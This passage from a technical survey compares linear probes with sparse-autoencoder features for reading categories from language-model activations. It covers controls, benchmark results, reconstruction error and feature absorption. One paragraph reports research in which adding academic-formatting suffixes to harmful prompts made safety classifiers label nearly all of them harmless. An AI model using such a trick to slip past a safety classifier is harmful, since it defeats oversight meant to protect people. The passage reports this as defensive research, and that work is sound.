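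These controls can't replace each other. Suppose a probe for spam has an AUC of 0.99 on the full activations, 0.97 on a random projection to 64 dimensions, and 0.50 when trained on shuffled labels. The signal is real and easy to read from arbitrary mixtures of coordinates, but these results don't show that the model learned it, because a probe on an untrained model might score 0.95.

### Shuffled labels

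*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) used logistic regression to identify which of eleven languages a text was in. To estimate chance performance, the study shuffled the language labels across all the texts five times and repeated the whole cross-validation each time. The eleven languages are equally common, so guessing gives 9.1%, and the shuffled scores should be close to that. The paper rightly calls the result an empirical chance reference rather than a statistical lower bound. By luck alone, a real score would beat all five shuffled scores one time in six, so a proper significance test needs hundreds of shuffles.

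Shuffling the labels is most useful for catching mistakes in the procedure. If a researcher selects features using all the labels before splitting off a test set, the shuffled run will also score above chance, provided it repeats the selection step. But shuffling misses two common problems. If the same message appears in both the training and test sets, shuffling usually gives the copies different labels, so the duplicates inflate the real score but not the control score. Shuffling also breaks the link between the label and a misleading cue such as final punctuation, so the control can't show whether the real result depends on that cue.

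Training accuracy on shuffled labels measures how easily the probe memorises. A full probe trained on fewer messages than there are coordinates can reach 100% even when the labels are shuffled.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a related control, the "control task", which gives each word a random label and keeps it the same wherever the word appears. A probe can do well on held-out text only by memorising which word has which label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) applied this control to probes for word identity and grammatical inflection in recent language models, and found that some of the extra signal nonlinear probes pick up reflects memorisation.

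### An untrained network is a strong baseline

The comparison of trained and untrained vision models by Kutluozen and colleagues shows how much a random network can provide, and how easily the comparison goes wrong. They rendered 10,000 cartoon scenes in each of two visual styles. Every scene contained four people and two animals at random positions. They then used linear regression to read the twelve position coordinates from DINOv3's 768-dimensional summary vector, and did the same with a freshly initialised copy of the network. The task is regression and not classification, so the score is R², the share of the variance in the positions that the readout explains:

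| | Pretrained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| People, fixed penalty | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| Animals, fixed penalty | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| All positions, fixed penalty | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| All positions, tuned penalty | 0.91 | 0.66 |

With a fixed penalty, pretraining appears to add 0.55. Tuning the penalty separately for each network reduces the gain to 0.25, so more than half of the apparent benefit came from the choice of penalty. The fixed-penalty scores show that training helps more on animals than on people. The animals are small, and random features capture little about them. The untrained network explained 3% of the variance in the turtle's horizontal position, compared with 76% for the pretrained one. Kutluozen and colleagues report that the gap on animals remains after tuning.

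A simpler baseline, a linear readout of the raw pixels after shrinking each picture to 32 by 32, reached 0.995, which makes even 0.91 less impressive. An untrained ResNet-50 reached 0.95, slightly above the 0.93 of its pretrained version. The positions were linearly readable before any network processed the picture, so a high score on the pretrained features can't show that training made them readable.

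Predicting 40 yes-or-no attributes from photographs of faces is closer to a category task. DINOv3 had an R² of 0.39 on this task, and its untrained copies averaged 0.07. The relative difference is much larger here, but these probes also used a fixed penalty, which may again explain part of it.

An untrained copy of a language model should be a strong baseline for any category whose texts differ in vocabulary. It gives each token a random embedding, and its attention blocks mix the earlier tokens without much selectivity, so the activation at the last token is roughly a random projection of the message's word counts. Word counts alone identify a lot of spam. A classifier on the text itself, like the one Kazei used, provides a similar comparison more directly.

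### Random nonlinear features

The lemma and the two-class calculation both concern linear maps. Ghojogh and colleagues distinguish these from nonlinear random projections, which apply a nonlinear function after the random linear step. A standard example is random Fourier features, each of the form cos(w·x + b), with w and b drawn at random.

A linear random projection can never beat the best linear probe on the full activations, but a nonlinear expansion can. In the earlier example, spam messages are at −2 and +2 on some coordinate and ordinary messages are at 0. A few dozen random cosines of that coordinate would almost certainly separate the classes, because some combination of them is high at both −2 and +2 and low at 0.

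Kutluozen and colleagues prove that random features make smooth properties linearly readable, and that a number of features proportional to 1/ε is enough, where ε is the allowed squared error. In their simulation, they encoded two numbers using 256 random cosines and passed the result through a random neural network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear readout recovered the two numbers almost perfectly, as well as it did from a network trained to output them.

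Random features of the raw input test whether the model's training was necessary, much as an untrained network does. Random features of a trained activation test whether a category is present there in a form that the full linear probe can't read. Like random features, a sparse autoencoder applies a nonlinear function to weighted sums of the activation, so a version with parts frozen at random values is a natural control for its learned dictionary.

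## Sparse autoencoder latents as features

Unlike random features, sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents use weights learned from a large set of unlabelled activations. If some of the SAE's dictionary directions match recognisable concepts, a probe for spam may need only a few of them.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

The encoder turns an activation x into a code z of m latents, where m is usually much larger than the number of coordinates in x:

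z = σ(Ex + a)

E is a matrix with one row of weights per latent, a is a list of offsets, and σ is a function that sets most latents to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the dictionary directions D₁, …, Dₘ, which are the columns of a matrix D:

x̂ = b + Dz = b + z₁D₁ + … + zₘDₘ

Training minimises the average over many activations of a loss that Lamsiyah and colleagues write as

‖x − x̂‖² + λΩ(z)

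The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is larger when the code is less sparse, and λ sets the balance between them. Neither term uses category labels.

SAE designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. The original design uses a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and an L1 penalty, in which Ω is the sum of the latents. This penalty also shrinks the latents that should be active. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent, sets anything below it to zero, and leaves larger values unchanged. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest latents and sets the rest to zero.

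Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs, includes dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents for Gemma-2-9B. One of the 131,000-latent SAEs has an L0 of 114, so fewer than one latent in a thousand is active on a typical token. Liu and Han (2026) report in *ICA Lens* that each SAE in the collection was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens.

### What a probe on the latents can copy

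A linear probe with weights w on the reconstruction gives the score

w·x̂ = w·b + (w·D₁)z₁ + … + (w·Dₘ)zₘ

This is also a linear probe on the latents, in which latent j has the weight w·Dⱼ. A probe on all the latents can therefore copy any linear probe on the reconstruction. It can't always copy a probe on the original activation, because

w·x = w·x̂ + w·(x − x̂)

and the last term depends on the reconstruction error, which the decoder can't recover from the latents.

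The latents can't add information about a message's category, but their nonlinearity can make that information easier to read, as in the earlier example of spam at −2 and +2. They can also reduce the number of parameters a probe has to learn. If one latent is active mainly on spam, a probe needs only a weight and a threshold, while a full probe on Gemma-2-9B has to estimate 3,584 weights. The SAE learned its latents from billions of unlabelled tokens, so an SAE probe trained on 1,000 labelled messages draws on far more data than a full probe trained on the same messages.

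### The usual sparse probe

Kantamneni and colleagues build a sparse probe in three steps. They encode the training activations and compute, for each latent j,

| average of zⱼ over positive examples − average of zⱼ over negative examples |

They keep the k latents with the largest differences and fit a logistic regression to them with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. Unlike an L2 penalty, it can set weights to exactly zero. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) selects latents the same way.

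Ranking by the difference in averages has the same weakness as the centroid template, because it ignores the spread within each class. A hand-made dictionary for the two-class example shows the effect. Each axis has two latents, max(xᵢ, 0) and max(−xᵢ, 0), where xᵢ is the coordinate measured from the midpoint between the classes. These 200 latents rebuild every activation exactly, so a probe on all of them can reach the full probe's accuracy of 0.935.

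The difference in averages is 2 for each axis 1 latent, 1.5 for each axis 2 latent and 0 for the others. The ranking therefore puts both latents from the noisy axis first:

| Latents kept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

Ranking the latents by their individual accuracy would put an axis 2 latent first and reach 0.93 with k = 1. A low score at small k can therefore come from the selection rule even when the dictionary contains a good latent. (This dictionary isn't sparse, since half of its latents are active on every activation. The example's Gaussian noise has no sparse structure for an SAE to find.)

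A trained dictionary may also have no single latent for the category. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe two common reasons. In splitting, several latents each cover part of a concept, so one might respond to prize scams and another to loan offers. In absorption, a specialised latent also represents a broader property, and the latent for the broader property stays at zero on some texts that have that property.

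### The 113-task comparison

Kantamneni and colleagues tested sparse probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks. These ranged from simple ones, such as whether a text contained the phrase "living room", to much harder ones, such as whether a headline had run on the front page or whether one sentence logically entailed another. Every probe in the main comparison read the last token at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B.

They compared the sparse probes with five methods that used the raw activations:

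- logistic regression with an L2 penalty
- logistic regression without a penalty on up to 100 principal components
- nearest neighbours, which classifies a text by the most similar training examples
- boosted decision trees
- neural networks with one to three small hidden layers

For each task, they picked the method with the best validation AUC and recorded its test AUC, once with the five baselines alone and once with SAE probes added. The difference in test AUC measures how much SAEs would help a researcher who can't see the test labels. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by the study's two lead authors, Subhash and Josh, reports that SAE probes at first appeared to win on some very noisy datasets, but the advantage disappeared once they chose methods by validation score instead of taking the best test score.

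With ample training data and balanced classes, this procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. Adding probes to choose from can lower the test AUC because validation scores are noisy. With 1,024 training examples, about 205 went to validation, and an AUC of 0.95 measured on that many examples has a typical error of about 0.016. The study added SAE probes from three dictionary sizes with k = 16 and k = 128, which gave them several chances to score highest by luck. Noise doesn't explain the whole result, since SAE probes also did worse on average when Kantamneni and colleagues compared test scores directly.

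The main tests were repeated on Llama-3.1-8B with a TopK SAE of about 128,000 latents. SAE probes again gave no overall benefit, although they did clearly better on a few individual tasks.

### The effects of k, L0 and width

Test AUC rose on almost every task as k increased from 1 to 512, usually gradually but sometimes with a sharp jump. Using more latents therefore tends to make the probe more accurate but harder to interpret. A person can read the descriptions of 16 latents and judge whether they make sense, but 128 weighted latents are hardly easier to understand than a full probe.

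A higher L0 also helped, which is consistent with sparse codes discarding useful information, since a denser code usually reproduces more of the activation. Increasing the width from 16,000 latents to a million made almost no difference, and the smaller dictionaries did slightly better on average. A larger dictionary might supply missing concepts, but it can also split concepts more finely, which makes a fixed k more restrictive.

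Newer SAE designs have not clearly helped either. Kantamneni and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B to compare eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, and found a slight improvement over time that was not statistically significant. Subhash and Josh conclude that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to usefulness. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* cites an earlier result consistent with this, in which whitening the activations improved sparse probing but worsened reconstruction.

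The gap can disappear on easier tasks. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) trained logistic probes on SAE codes and on raw activations for eight text-classification datasets, and both kinds of probe averaged 92.21. A slower method that solves for the best sparse code of each text separately, instead of using a fixed encoder, reached 92.38. That 0.17 gain is about as large as the uncertainty in the raw-activation score (±0.16).

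### Scarce data, rare classes and wrong labels

Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAE probes to be most useful when a full probe is hard to train. A small set of meaningful latents might then compensate for the information lost in encoding. They tested three such conditions on all 113 tasks:

| Condition | Range tested |
|---|---|
| Data scarcity | 2 to 1,024 training examples |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples |
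| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped |

Adding SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance at any level of scarcity or imbalance. The selection procedure did choose them more often, on up to 40 tasks. With very few examples, this was mostly because several methods had perfect validation scores and the study broke ties in favour of SAEs.

In the label-noise tests, the flipped labels also made the validation scores unreliable, so the study instead compared logistic regression on raw activations directly with one SAE probe, which used 128 latents from the smallest dictionary. The SAE probe did worse on average but better on many individual tasks.

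### The "living room" latent

To test probes on data unlike their training data, Kantamneni and colleagues trained them on eight tasks and then changed the test texts. They translated some texts, altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters in others, and used harder versions of two standard language tests. Logistic regression on raw activations generally performed better than an SAE probe. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues likewise found that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike the training data.

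In the task of detecting "living room", for example, a single latent whose description mentions living rooms and parlours had an AUC of 0.99 on the English texts and 0.64 on French translations. When the researchers had the phrase translated into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. The latent depended heavily on the English wording, although its description suggested a concept.

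Misleading extra latents were a smaller problem. For three tasks on which SAE probes transferred badly, the researchers had one language model describe the top eight latents and another rank the descriptions by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC on shifted texts by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a question-answering task, but didn't help on the third. Both gains were much smaller than the loss from shifting the data. The ranking was also imperfect, since the "living room" latent that scored best on French texts was described as being about laboratory equipment and ranked last.

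### Finding flaws in the datasets

Single latents were more useful for checking the data. One latent scored between 0.988 and 1.000 on four tasks, three of which involved different news topics. Kantamneni and colleagues attribute these scores to text length, so a high score on those news tasks may be weak evidence that the model represents the topic.

Another latent, active on ungrammatical text, led them to labelling errors in CoLA, a standard set of sentences marked as grammatical or not. Many sentences that activated the latent but were labelled grammatical, such as "He will can go", were ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000 sentences.

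The researchers then trained classifiers on the original labels and scored their predictions against the majority vote. The single latent, a 128-latent probe and the full probe were about equally accurate overall. Where the original label disagreed with the vote, the single latent agreed with the vote most often and the full probe least often. This suggests that the more flexible classifiers had learned some of the labelling errors. Since overall accuracy was similar, the latent must have done worse on the sentences where the original label matched the vote.

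Logistic regression could also find mislabelled sentences once the researchers examined cases where its confident predictions contradicted the labels. The SAE's advantage here was convenience, because a public website already provided descriptions and example texts for its latents.

### How pooling produced an apparent advantage

Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes won on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%, when the probes used each latent's maximum value over the text. They compared these max-pooled probes, which used 128 latents, with last-token baselines.

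Max pooling is a poor choice for raw activations, so applying it to both raw activations and latents doesn't give a fair comparison. The largest value of coordinate 1 might come from the third token and that of coordinate 2 from the twentieth. A weighted sum of these maxima mixes different tokens and may not match the model's activation at any of them. A latent is already a combination of coordinates at a single token, so its maximum measures how strongly that combination appeared anywhere in the text.

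For a stronger baseline, the researchers trained an attention-pooled probe on the raw activations:

score = Σ αₜ(xₜ·v), where the αₜ are the softmax of the values xₜ·q

Here xₜ is the activation at token t. The vector v gives each token a score, and q determines its weight. The probe learns both vectors from the labels. The SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7% when this baseline was added and both the SAE and baseline probes used whichever version, pooled or last-token, had the better validation score.

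The study describes a random sample of 60 datasets, but the percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. If the total was 46, the fall caused by the stronger baseline comes from only five datasets.

### Two favourable studies

Results from Anthropic's interpretability team prompted this test. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to detect harmful prompts about biological weapons. They compared SAE latents with raw activations as classifier inputs, in an 18-layer model and in Claude 3 Sonnet, and trained some of their SAEs on extra biology text.

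Max-pooled latents matched or slightly outperformed raw activations on test prompts written by a language model. On prompts written by people, raw activations were slightly better in Sonnet. Latents had their largest advantage on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or converted into encodings such as base64, with an AUC of 0.96 compared with 0.90 for raw activations. The "living room" latent showed the opposite pattern. The extra biology text may have helped, but the result covers only one topic, and the team asks readers to treat it like preliminary work shared at a lab meeting.

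Latents also exposed a flaw in the training data. One latent that was active on instructions about academic formatting had a large weight towards "harmless", because such instructions were more common in the harmless training prompts. The researchers added each of three suffixes of this kind to 300 harmful prompts. Both the latent classifier and the one using raw activations then labelled almost all of the resulting 900 prompts harmless. An attack based on the most heavily weighted raw coordinates was much less effective, so the flaw was easier to find using the latents.

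In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported a broader advantage on safety tasks such as detecting toxic text and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. They used Gemma 2 models and kept every latent instead of selecting k of them. For each text, they summed each latent's values over all tokens, then set the result to 1 if the sum exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise.

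Logistic regression on these binary features often beat both word counts and a last-token probe on raw activations. Its F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were above 0.8. On toxic text in five languages, the ranges across different amounts of training data were:

| Features | F1 |
|---|---|
| All latents, summed and made binary | 0.85–0.90 |
| Raw activation at the last token | 0.80–0.85 |
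| A few latents chosen by mean difference | 0.75–0.80 |

The ranking was less clear when the training and test languages varied. The full set of latents had the highest peak scores, but the small selected sets had higher average scores and their scores varied less.

### Why the studies disagree

Gallifant and colleagues found an advantage, but pooling over tokens can't alone explain why their results disagree with those of Kantamneni and colleagues. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that both studies tested pooled latents. The studies used different baselines, though. Gallifant and colleagues compared features from the whole text with raw activations from the last token only, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues' attention-pooled baseline could use every token.

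Feature selection also differed. Kantamneni and colleagues found that binary latents did worse, but this doesn't rule out an advantage for summed latents, because their test took the maximum over tokens, whereas Gallifant and colleagues took the sum.

The evidence shows that stronger baselines remove part of the SAE advantage. It won't be clear whether they would remove all of it on the safety tasks until someone runs the matched comparison that the survey recommends.

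### AxBench: finding a latent by its description

The studies above select latents using labelled examples. A researcher may instead search for a latent whose description matches the concept. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both approaches on 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from published descriptions of SAE latents, so each had a latent that was supposed to represent it. A language model wrote the positive examples, and methods that needed training had 144 examples per concept.

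| Readout | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Best single latent, chosen with labels | 0.917 |
| Word counts | 0.914 |
| Latent whose description named the concept | 0.695 |
| First principal component | 0.652 |

The difference of means and the linear probe are statistically tied. The gap between the two SAE scores is much larger than the gap between the better one and the probe, so most of the SAE's shortfall comes from relying on the latent's description, not from the lack of a suitable latent. Wu and colleagues partly blame automatic descriptions, which often cover particular words and miss broader concepts.

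The low PCA score isn't evidence against PCA-reduced probes, because this test used only one component. Word counts scored within 0.003 of the best latent, so many of these concepts must be recognisable from vocabulary alone. The benchmark is therefore a weak test of whether latents capture more than vocabulary.

The gap between methods was wider when concepts were rare. When Wu and colleagues added enough negative examples to bring positives down to about 1%, the F1 at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B fell from 0.77 to 0.28 for the described latent and from 0.92 to 0.71 for the difference of means.

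### ICA, PCA and SAE features at equal k

SAE latents might work better than principal components at small k because the dictionary is sparse, or because variance is a poor criterion for choosing directions. Liu and Han use independent component analysis (ICA) to help separate these explanations. ICA whitens the activations, then rotates the axes so that the values along each one are as far as possible from a Gaussian distribution, because a direction for a specific concept, unlike a random mixture of many signals, should be near zero on most tokens and large on a few.

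One study compared ICA, PCA and public SAEs on eight classification datasets, using two layers each of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. For each value of k, the researchers selected the k features that best separated the classes in the training data and trained a linear probe on them. ICA and PCA components can be positive or negative, so they split each one into two nonnegative features to match the SAE latents.

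ICA was competitive with the SAEs in all three models and consistently more accurate than PCA. On one Gemma layer, it beat SAEs restricted to smaller dictionaries. ICA used only a million activations per layer, while each public SAE was trained on billions of tokens. So a large sparse dictionary isn't necessary for good results with few features. The comparison didn't include a full probe, so it doesn't show how much accuracy was lost by using small feature sets.

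In the two-class example, the class direction is the only one along which the whitened data isn't Gaussian, because the two classes form two humps. With enough data, ICA would find that direction without labels, and a classifier using it alone would have an accuracy of 0.935, compared with 0.581 for PCA's first component. Real activations have many non-Gaussian directions, so labels are still needed to identify the relevant one.

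### What defenders of SAEs reply

In a comment on the post by Subhash and Josh, Till argued that using one layer for every task puts sparse probes at a disadvantage. A concept might have a clear direction at layer 12 but not at layer 20. At layer 20, a full probe could still combine hundreds of weakly related directions, while a sparse probe could use only k latents. Till suggested letting every method choose from several layers. Someone from the study's side conceded that the fixed layer somewhat favours ordinary probes, but doubted that it made a big difference.

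AxBench partly supports that doubt. The linear probe beat the best single latent at all four layers tested, by 0.009 to 0.035. But AxBench tested only two layers per model and didn't select the better one for each method, so the objection still applies to tasks that need several latents.

Till also argued that even an SAE with a perfect latent for every feature the model uses might do worse in this comparison. The model may have no feature for "front-page headline", or it may represent the category through many small features. A low score would then reflect a mismatch between the human category and the model's features rather than a flaw in the SAE.

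*SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids that mismatch by building artificial activations from known features and testing how well SAEs detect those same features. Logistic probes reached an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE design reached about 0.88. Trained SAEs therefore lose accuracy even when the categories are exactly the features they are supposed to find. However, the probes had the large advantage of training on well over a million labelled activations.

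Some defend SAEs as tools for finding concepts nobody has named yet, and this defense is the hardest to answer with probe scores. A supervised probe needs labels, whereas an SAE supplies thousands of candidate features to inspect without them. Researchers found the academic-formatting cue and the CoLA errors in this way, without looking for them. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned supervised probe when the category is known, and see a stronger case for SAEs when a reusable set of features can serve many questions.

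Subhash and Josh accept part of this argument. They could eventually find the same dataset problems with ordinary probes, but the existing SAE tools made the work much easier. They also expect their method of inspecting an ordinary probe to miss a misleading cue that is only second or third in importance. They suggest SAEs might do better on a benchmark that requires a lot of interpretability work in a short time.

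## What a sparse dictionary leaves out, and what a random one already provides

A probe on SAE latents can't recover information in the reconstruction error, so it does badly if the category lies mainly there. It can also do badly when the reconstruction is good. The category may be spread over more latents than the probe is allowed to use, or the obvious latent may stay at zero on some examples while a more specific one is active instead (absorption). High scores also need careful interpretation, because dictionaries with random parts score surprisingly well.

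### When the category is in the reconstruction error

The SAE's training loss weights squared error equally in every direction, so leaving out a direction with little variance raises the loss only slightly, whatever that direction represents.

Suppose an SAE reconstructs every axis of the two-class example perfectly except axis 2, which it replaces with its average. Over all messages, the variance is 104 on axis 1, 3.25 on axis 2 and 98 on the remaining axes together. The reconstruction keeps 202 of the total variance of 205.25, or 98.4%. But the best linear probe on the reconstruction can use only axis 1, so accuracy falls from 0.935 to 0.58. A probe on the reconstruction error, which has 1.6% of the variance, would reach 0.933. An SAE that dropped axis 1 instead would keep only 49% of the variance but lower the probe's accuracy by just 0.002.

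Real SAEs seem to miss whole groups of directions. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) measured how well a linear map could predict an SAE's reconstruction error from the activation. The error is a fixed function of the activation, but there is no obvious reason for that function to be linear. A linear map would predict the error perfectly if the SAE's only flaw were omitting axis 2, but would probably predict much less of it if the error came mostly from activating slightly wrong sets of latents.

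Engels and colleagues used public SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, fitted the map on 150,000 tokens and tested it on 97,000 others. The map explained 15–72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, and explained less for wider SAEs and those with a higher L0. A linear probe also explained 70–95% of the variance in the error's squared length. They conclude that the SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces.

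In the middle layers, widening the dictionary while keeping L0 the same reduced only the linear part of the error, which a linear map could predict. The nonlinear part stayed at about the same share of the activation's variance. When Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part, the one for the nonlinear part had a higher reconstruction error and less interpretable latents. The features that the original SAE hadn't learned are therefore more likely to be in the linear part, where a linear probe could use them. The study used no category labels, so it doesn't show how often those features include a category such as spam.

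*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (2026) uses labels to train detectors that tell whether a model's fine-tuning data included a given document. It splits each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the error, then trains a separate detector on each. In Pythia models, detection was weaker on the reconstruction, and the error held much of the lost signal. Detectors trained on the error outperformed those trained on the reconstruction in ten model and SAE combinations from six architecture families. Document length, word counts and activation size did not explain the pattern, and a test with shuffled labels did not reproduce it.

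This is good evidence that a detectable category can lie mainly in the SAE's reconstruction error, but it may be an extreme case. A trace of one document probably changes the activation very little and rarely appears in other text, so an SAE gains almost nothing by giving it a latent. The detectors also read the reconstruction, not the latents, which may hold slightly more information because different codes can add up to the same reconstruction.

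### A high reconstruction score can hide a large loss

In many language models, a few coordinates take enormous values at a few token positions. These massive activations help attention heads attend to a token that carries little content. They also stretch the data so much that the first principal component accounts for 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models examined in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*.

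If the first component's share of the variance is w₁, the share that an SAE leaves unexplained is

total = w₁ · (share unexplained along component 1) + (1 − w₁) · (share unexplained elsewhere)

SAEs reconstruct the first principal component almost perfectly, so nearly all the variance they fail to explain lies outside it. If w₁ is the first component's share of the total variance, the unexplained fraction of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − w₁) times the unexplained fraction of the total. In Qwen-2.5-7B, where w₁ is 0.9989, that factor is about 890. The study's SAEs for this model explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

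The study also trained probes to see where the category information was. It averaged each text's activations over up to 64 tokens and fitted logistic regressions for four tasks: the sentiment of film reviews, the sentiment of product reviews, news topics and emotions. These are the average accuracies for four of the eight models tested:

| Model | Full activation | Without component 1 | Component 1 alone |
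|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 38.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 83.9% | 83.9% | 38.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 86.2% | 86.3% | 38.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.4% | 86.6% | 39.8% |

If the classes were equally common, guessing would average about 35% accuracy on these tasks. Always choosing the class that is actually most common would do slightly better. The first component therefore held almost no useful information about these categories, and removing it did not reduce accuracy. An SAE could get nearly all of its reconstruction score from a direction that a probe doesn't need.

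But better reconstruction of the rest didn't help the probes much either. Training further SAEs on activations without the first component reduced the remaining error in Qwen-2.5-7B by 34%, but a probe on 20 selected latents improved only from 78.9% to 79.3%. Across the eight models, the average change was always less than one percentage point. The recovered variance apparently held little information about these four categories that a probe could read from a small set of latents.

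The severity of the problem depends on how the developers prepared the activations. In Gemma Scope, the collection that Kantamneni and colleagues used for their main comparison, the unexplained share outside the first component is typically only a few per cent larger than the total unexplained share. In Qwen Scope, a similar collection for Qwen models, it is typically 99 times the total, but the ratio falls to about 1.03 after removing the 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths.

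### Categories that spread over many latents

The same four tasks show how accuracy depends on the number of latents. The study ranked the latents by mutual information, a measure of how much knowing whether a latent is active reduces uncertainty about the class:

| Model | 1 latent | 20 latents | 100 latents | Full activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 59.1% | 75.1% | 79.0% | 80.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 56.4% | 78.8% | 82.6% | 83.9% |
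| Qwen-2.5-7B | 58.2% | 78.9% | 82.0% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62.7% | 79.8% | 83.9% | 86.4% |

The score for one latent is low partly because a single number can hardly separate four news topics or six emotions. The gains from 20 to 100 latents are more informative. In GPT-2, 100 latents came within one point of the full probe, so most of the shortfall at 20 came from the limit on the number of latents rather than from reconstruction error. Qwen-2.5-7B still had a gap of 4.2 points at 100 latents. The missing information could be in the reconstruction error or in latents beyond the first 100.

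Some information may be poorly suited to a sparse code. Deng, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, suggest that activations contain a small component that is present on nearly every token and that the model needs. An SAE has to represent this component with latents that are almost always active. They added a dense linear map alongside the SAE. It compresses the activation to 24 numbers and expands it again, so the SAE only had to reconstruct the remainder.

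At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the dense path reduced the number of almost-always-active latents by up to 84%. It also improved sparse probing at the same L0 for both SAE designs tested. So at least part of the loss in sparse probes comes from using the sparse latents to represent the whole activation.

When Deng and colleagues then removed the 24-dimensional component from the activation, accuracy at classifying exam questions by topic fell from 98.7% to chance. Removing 2,048 latents associated with those topics left accuracy almost unchanged. The component nearly coincides with the top 24 principal components, but the small difference in directions had a large effect. Removing the component increased the model's next-token loss 7.5-fold, while removing those principal components increased it 2.8-fold.

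The fall to chance does not prove that the topic information is gone. A classifier that keeps its old weights can fail simply because removing a large component shifts all its inputs, even if the other 2,280 dimensions still hold the topic. Ruling this out requires retraining the classifier after the removal. The result for the 2,048 latents also bears more on removing topic information than on reading it. If thousands of latents carry overlapping information about a topic, a few may be enough to read it, while deleting many still leaves copies in the others.

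### Absorption: the latent that misses "short"

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) traced absorption to the sparsity penalty. Absorption happens when one feature implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S".

They reproduced the effect with four artificial features along perpendicular directions and an SAE with four latents. Feature 0 was present in 25% of the examples, and the others in 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned one latent for each. They then let feature 1 occur only with feature 0. The latent for feature 1 then combined the directions of both features, and the latent for feature 0 was inactive whenever feature 1 was present.

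Let f₀ and f₁ be the two directions, each of length 1. With separate latents, rebuilding f₀ + f₁ exactly takes two active latents whose values add up to 2. A single latent along (f₀ + f₁)/√2 also rebuilds it exactly, with a value of √2, or about 1.41. Training favors the second solution because it has a smaller L1 penalty and one fewer active latent.

The latent now misses 5 of every 25 positive examples of feature 0, so its AUC as a detector is 0.90. A linear probe on the activation still has an AUC of 1, and so does a probe that uses both latents. An absorbed category is still in the code, unlike a category lost in the reconstruction error. But a probe needs extra latents to cover the exceptions, which is a problem if there are many and k is small.

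Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language models using the first letters of words, a category whose labels are certain. They trained a linear probe for each letter on Gemma-2-2B and compared it with the latent whose encoder weights were most similar to the probe's. The F1 of these latents varied widely between SAEs, and no SAE matched the probes. Latents from SAEs with a low L0 tended to make few false detections but miss many words, while those from SAEs with a high L0 tended to do the opposite.

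In one SAE at layer 3, a latent for "starts with S" had an F1 of 0.81 but was inactive on "short", where a latent specific to that word was active instead. The second latent's direction was only about a fifth as well aligned with the "starts with S" probe, but it was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of the first-letter direction. Setting it to zero affected the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than zeroing any other latent did. This effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the latent, which confirms that the latent carried spelling information.

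They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. A larger dictionary has more room for specific latents that can absorb a general one. This may partly explain why width made so little difference to the sparse probes of Kantamneni and colleagues. The measured rates are probably too low, because the test counts only cases in which one absorbing latent clearly dominates and the main latents are completely inactive.

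Splitting is easier to deal with than absorption. In an SAE at layer 0, one latent was active on words that start with a lowercase "l" and another on words that start with a capital "L". A probe on both latents had a much higher F1 than a probe on one, and a person can easily recognise the pair. Absorption leaves scattered exceptions, which a researcher who looks only at the latent's strongest examples will never see.

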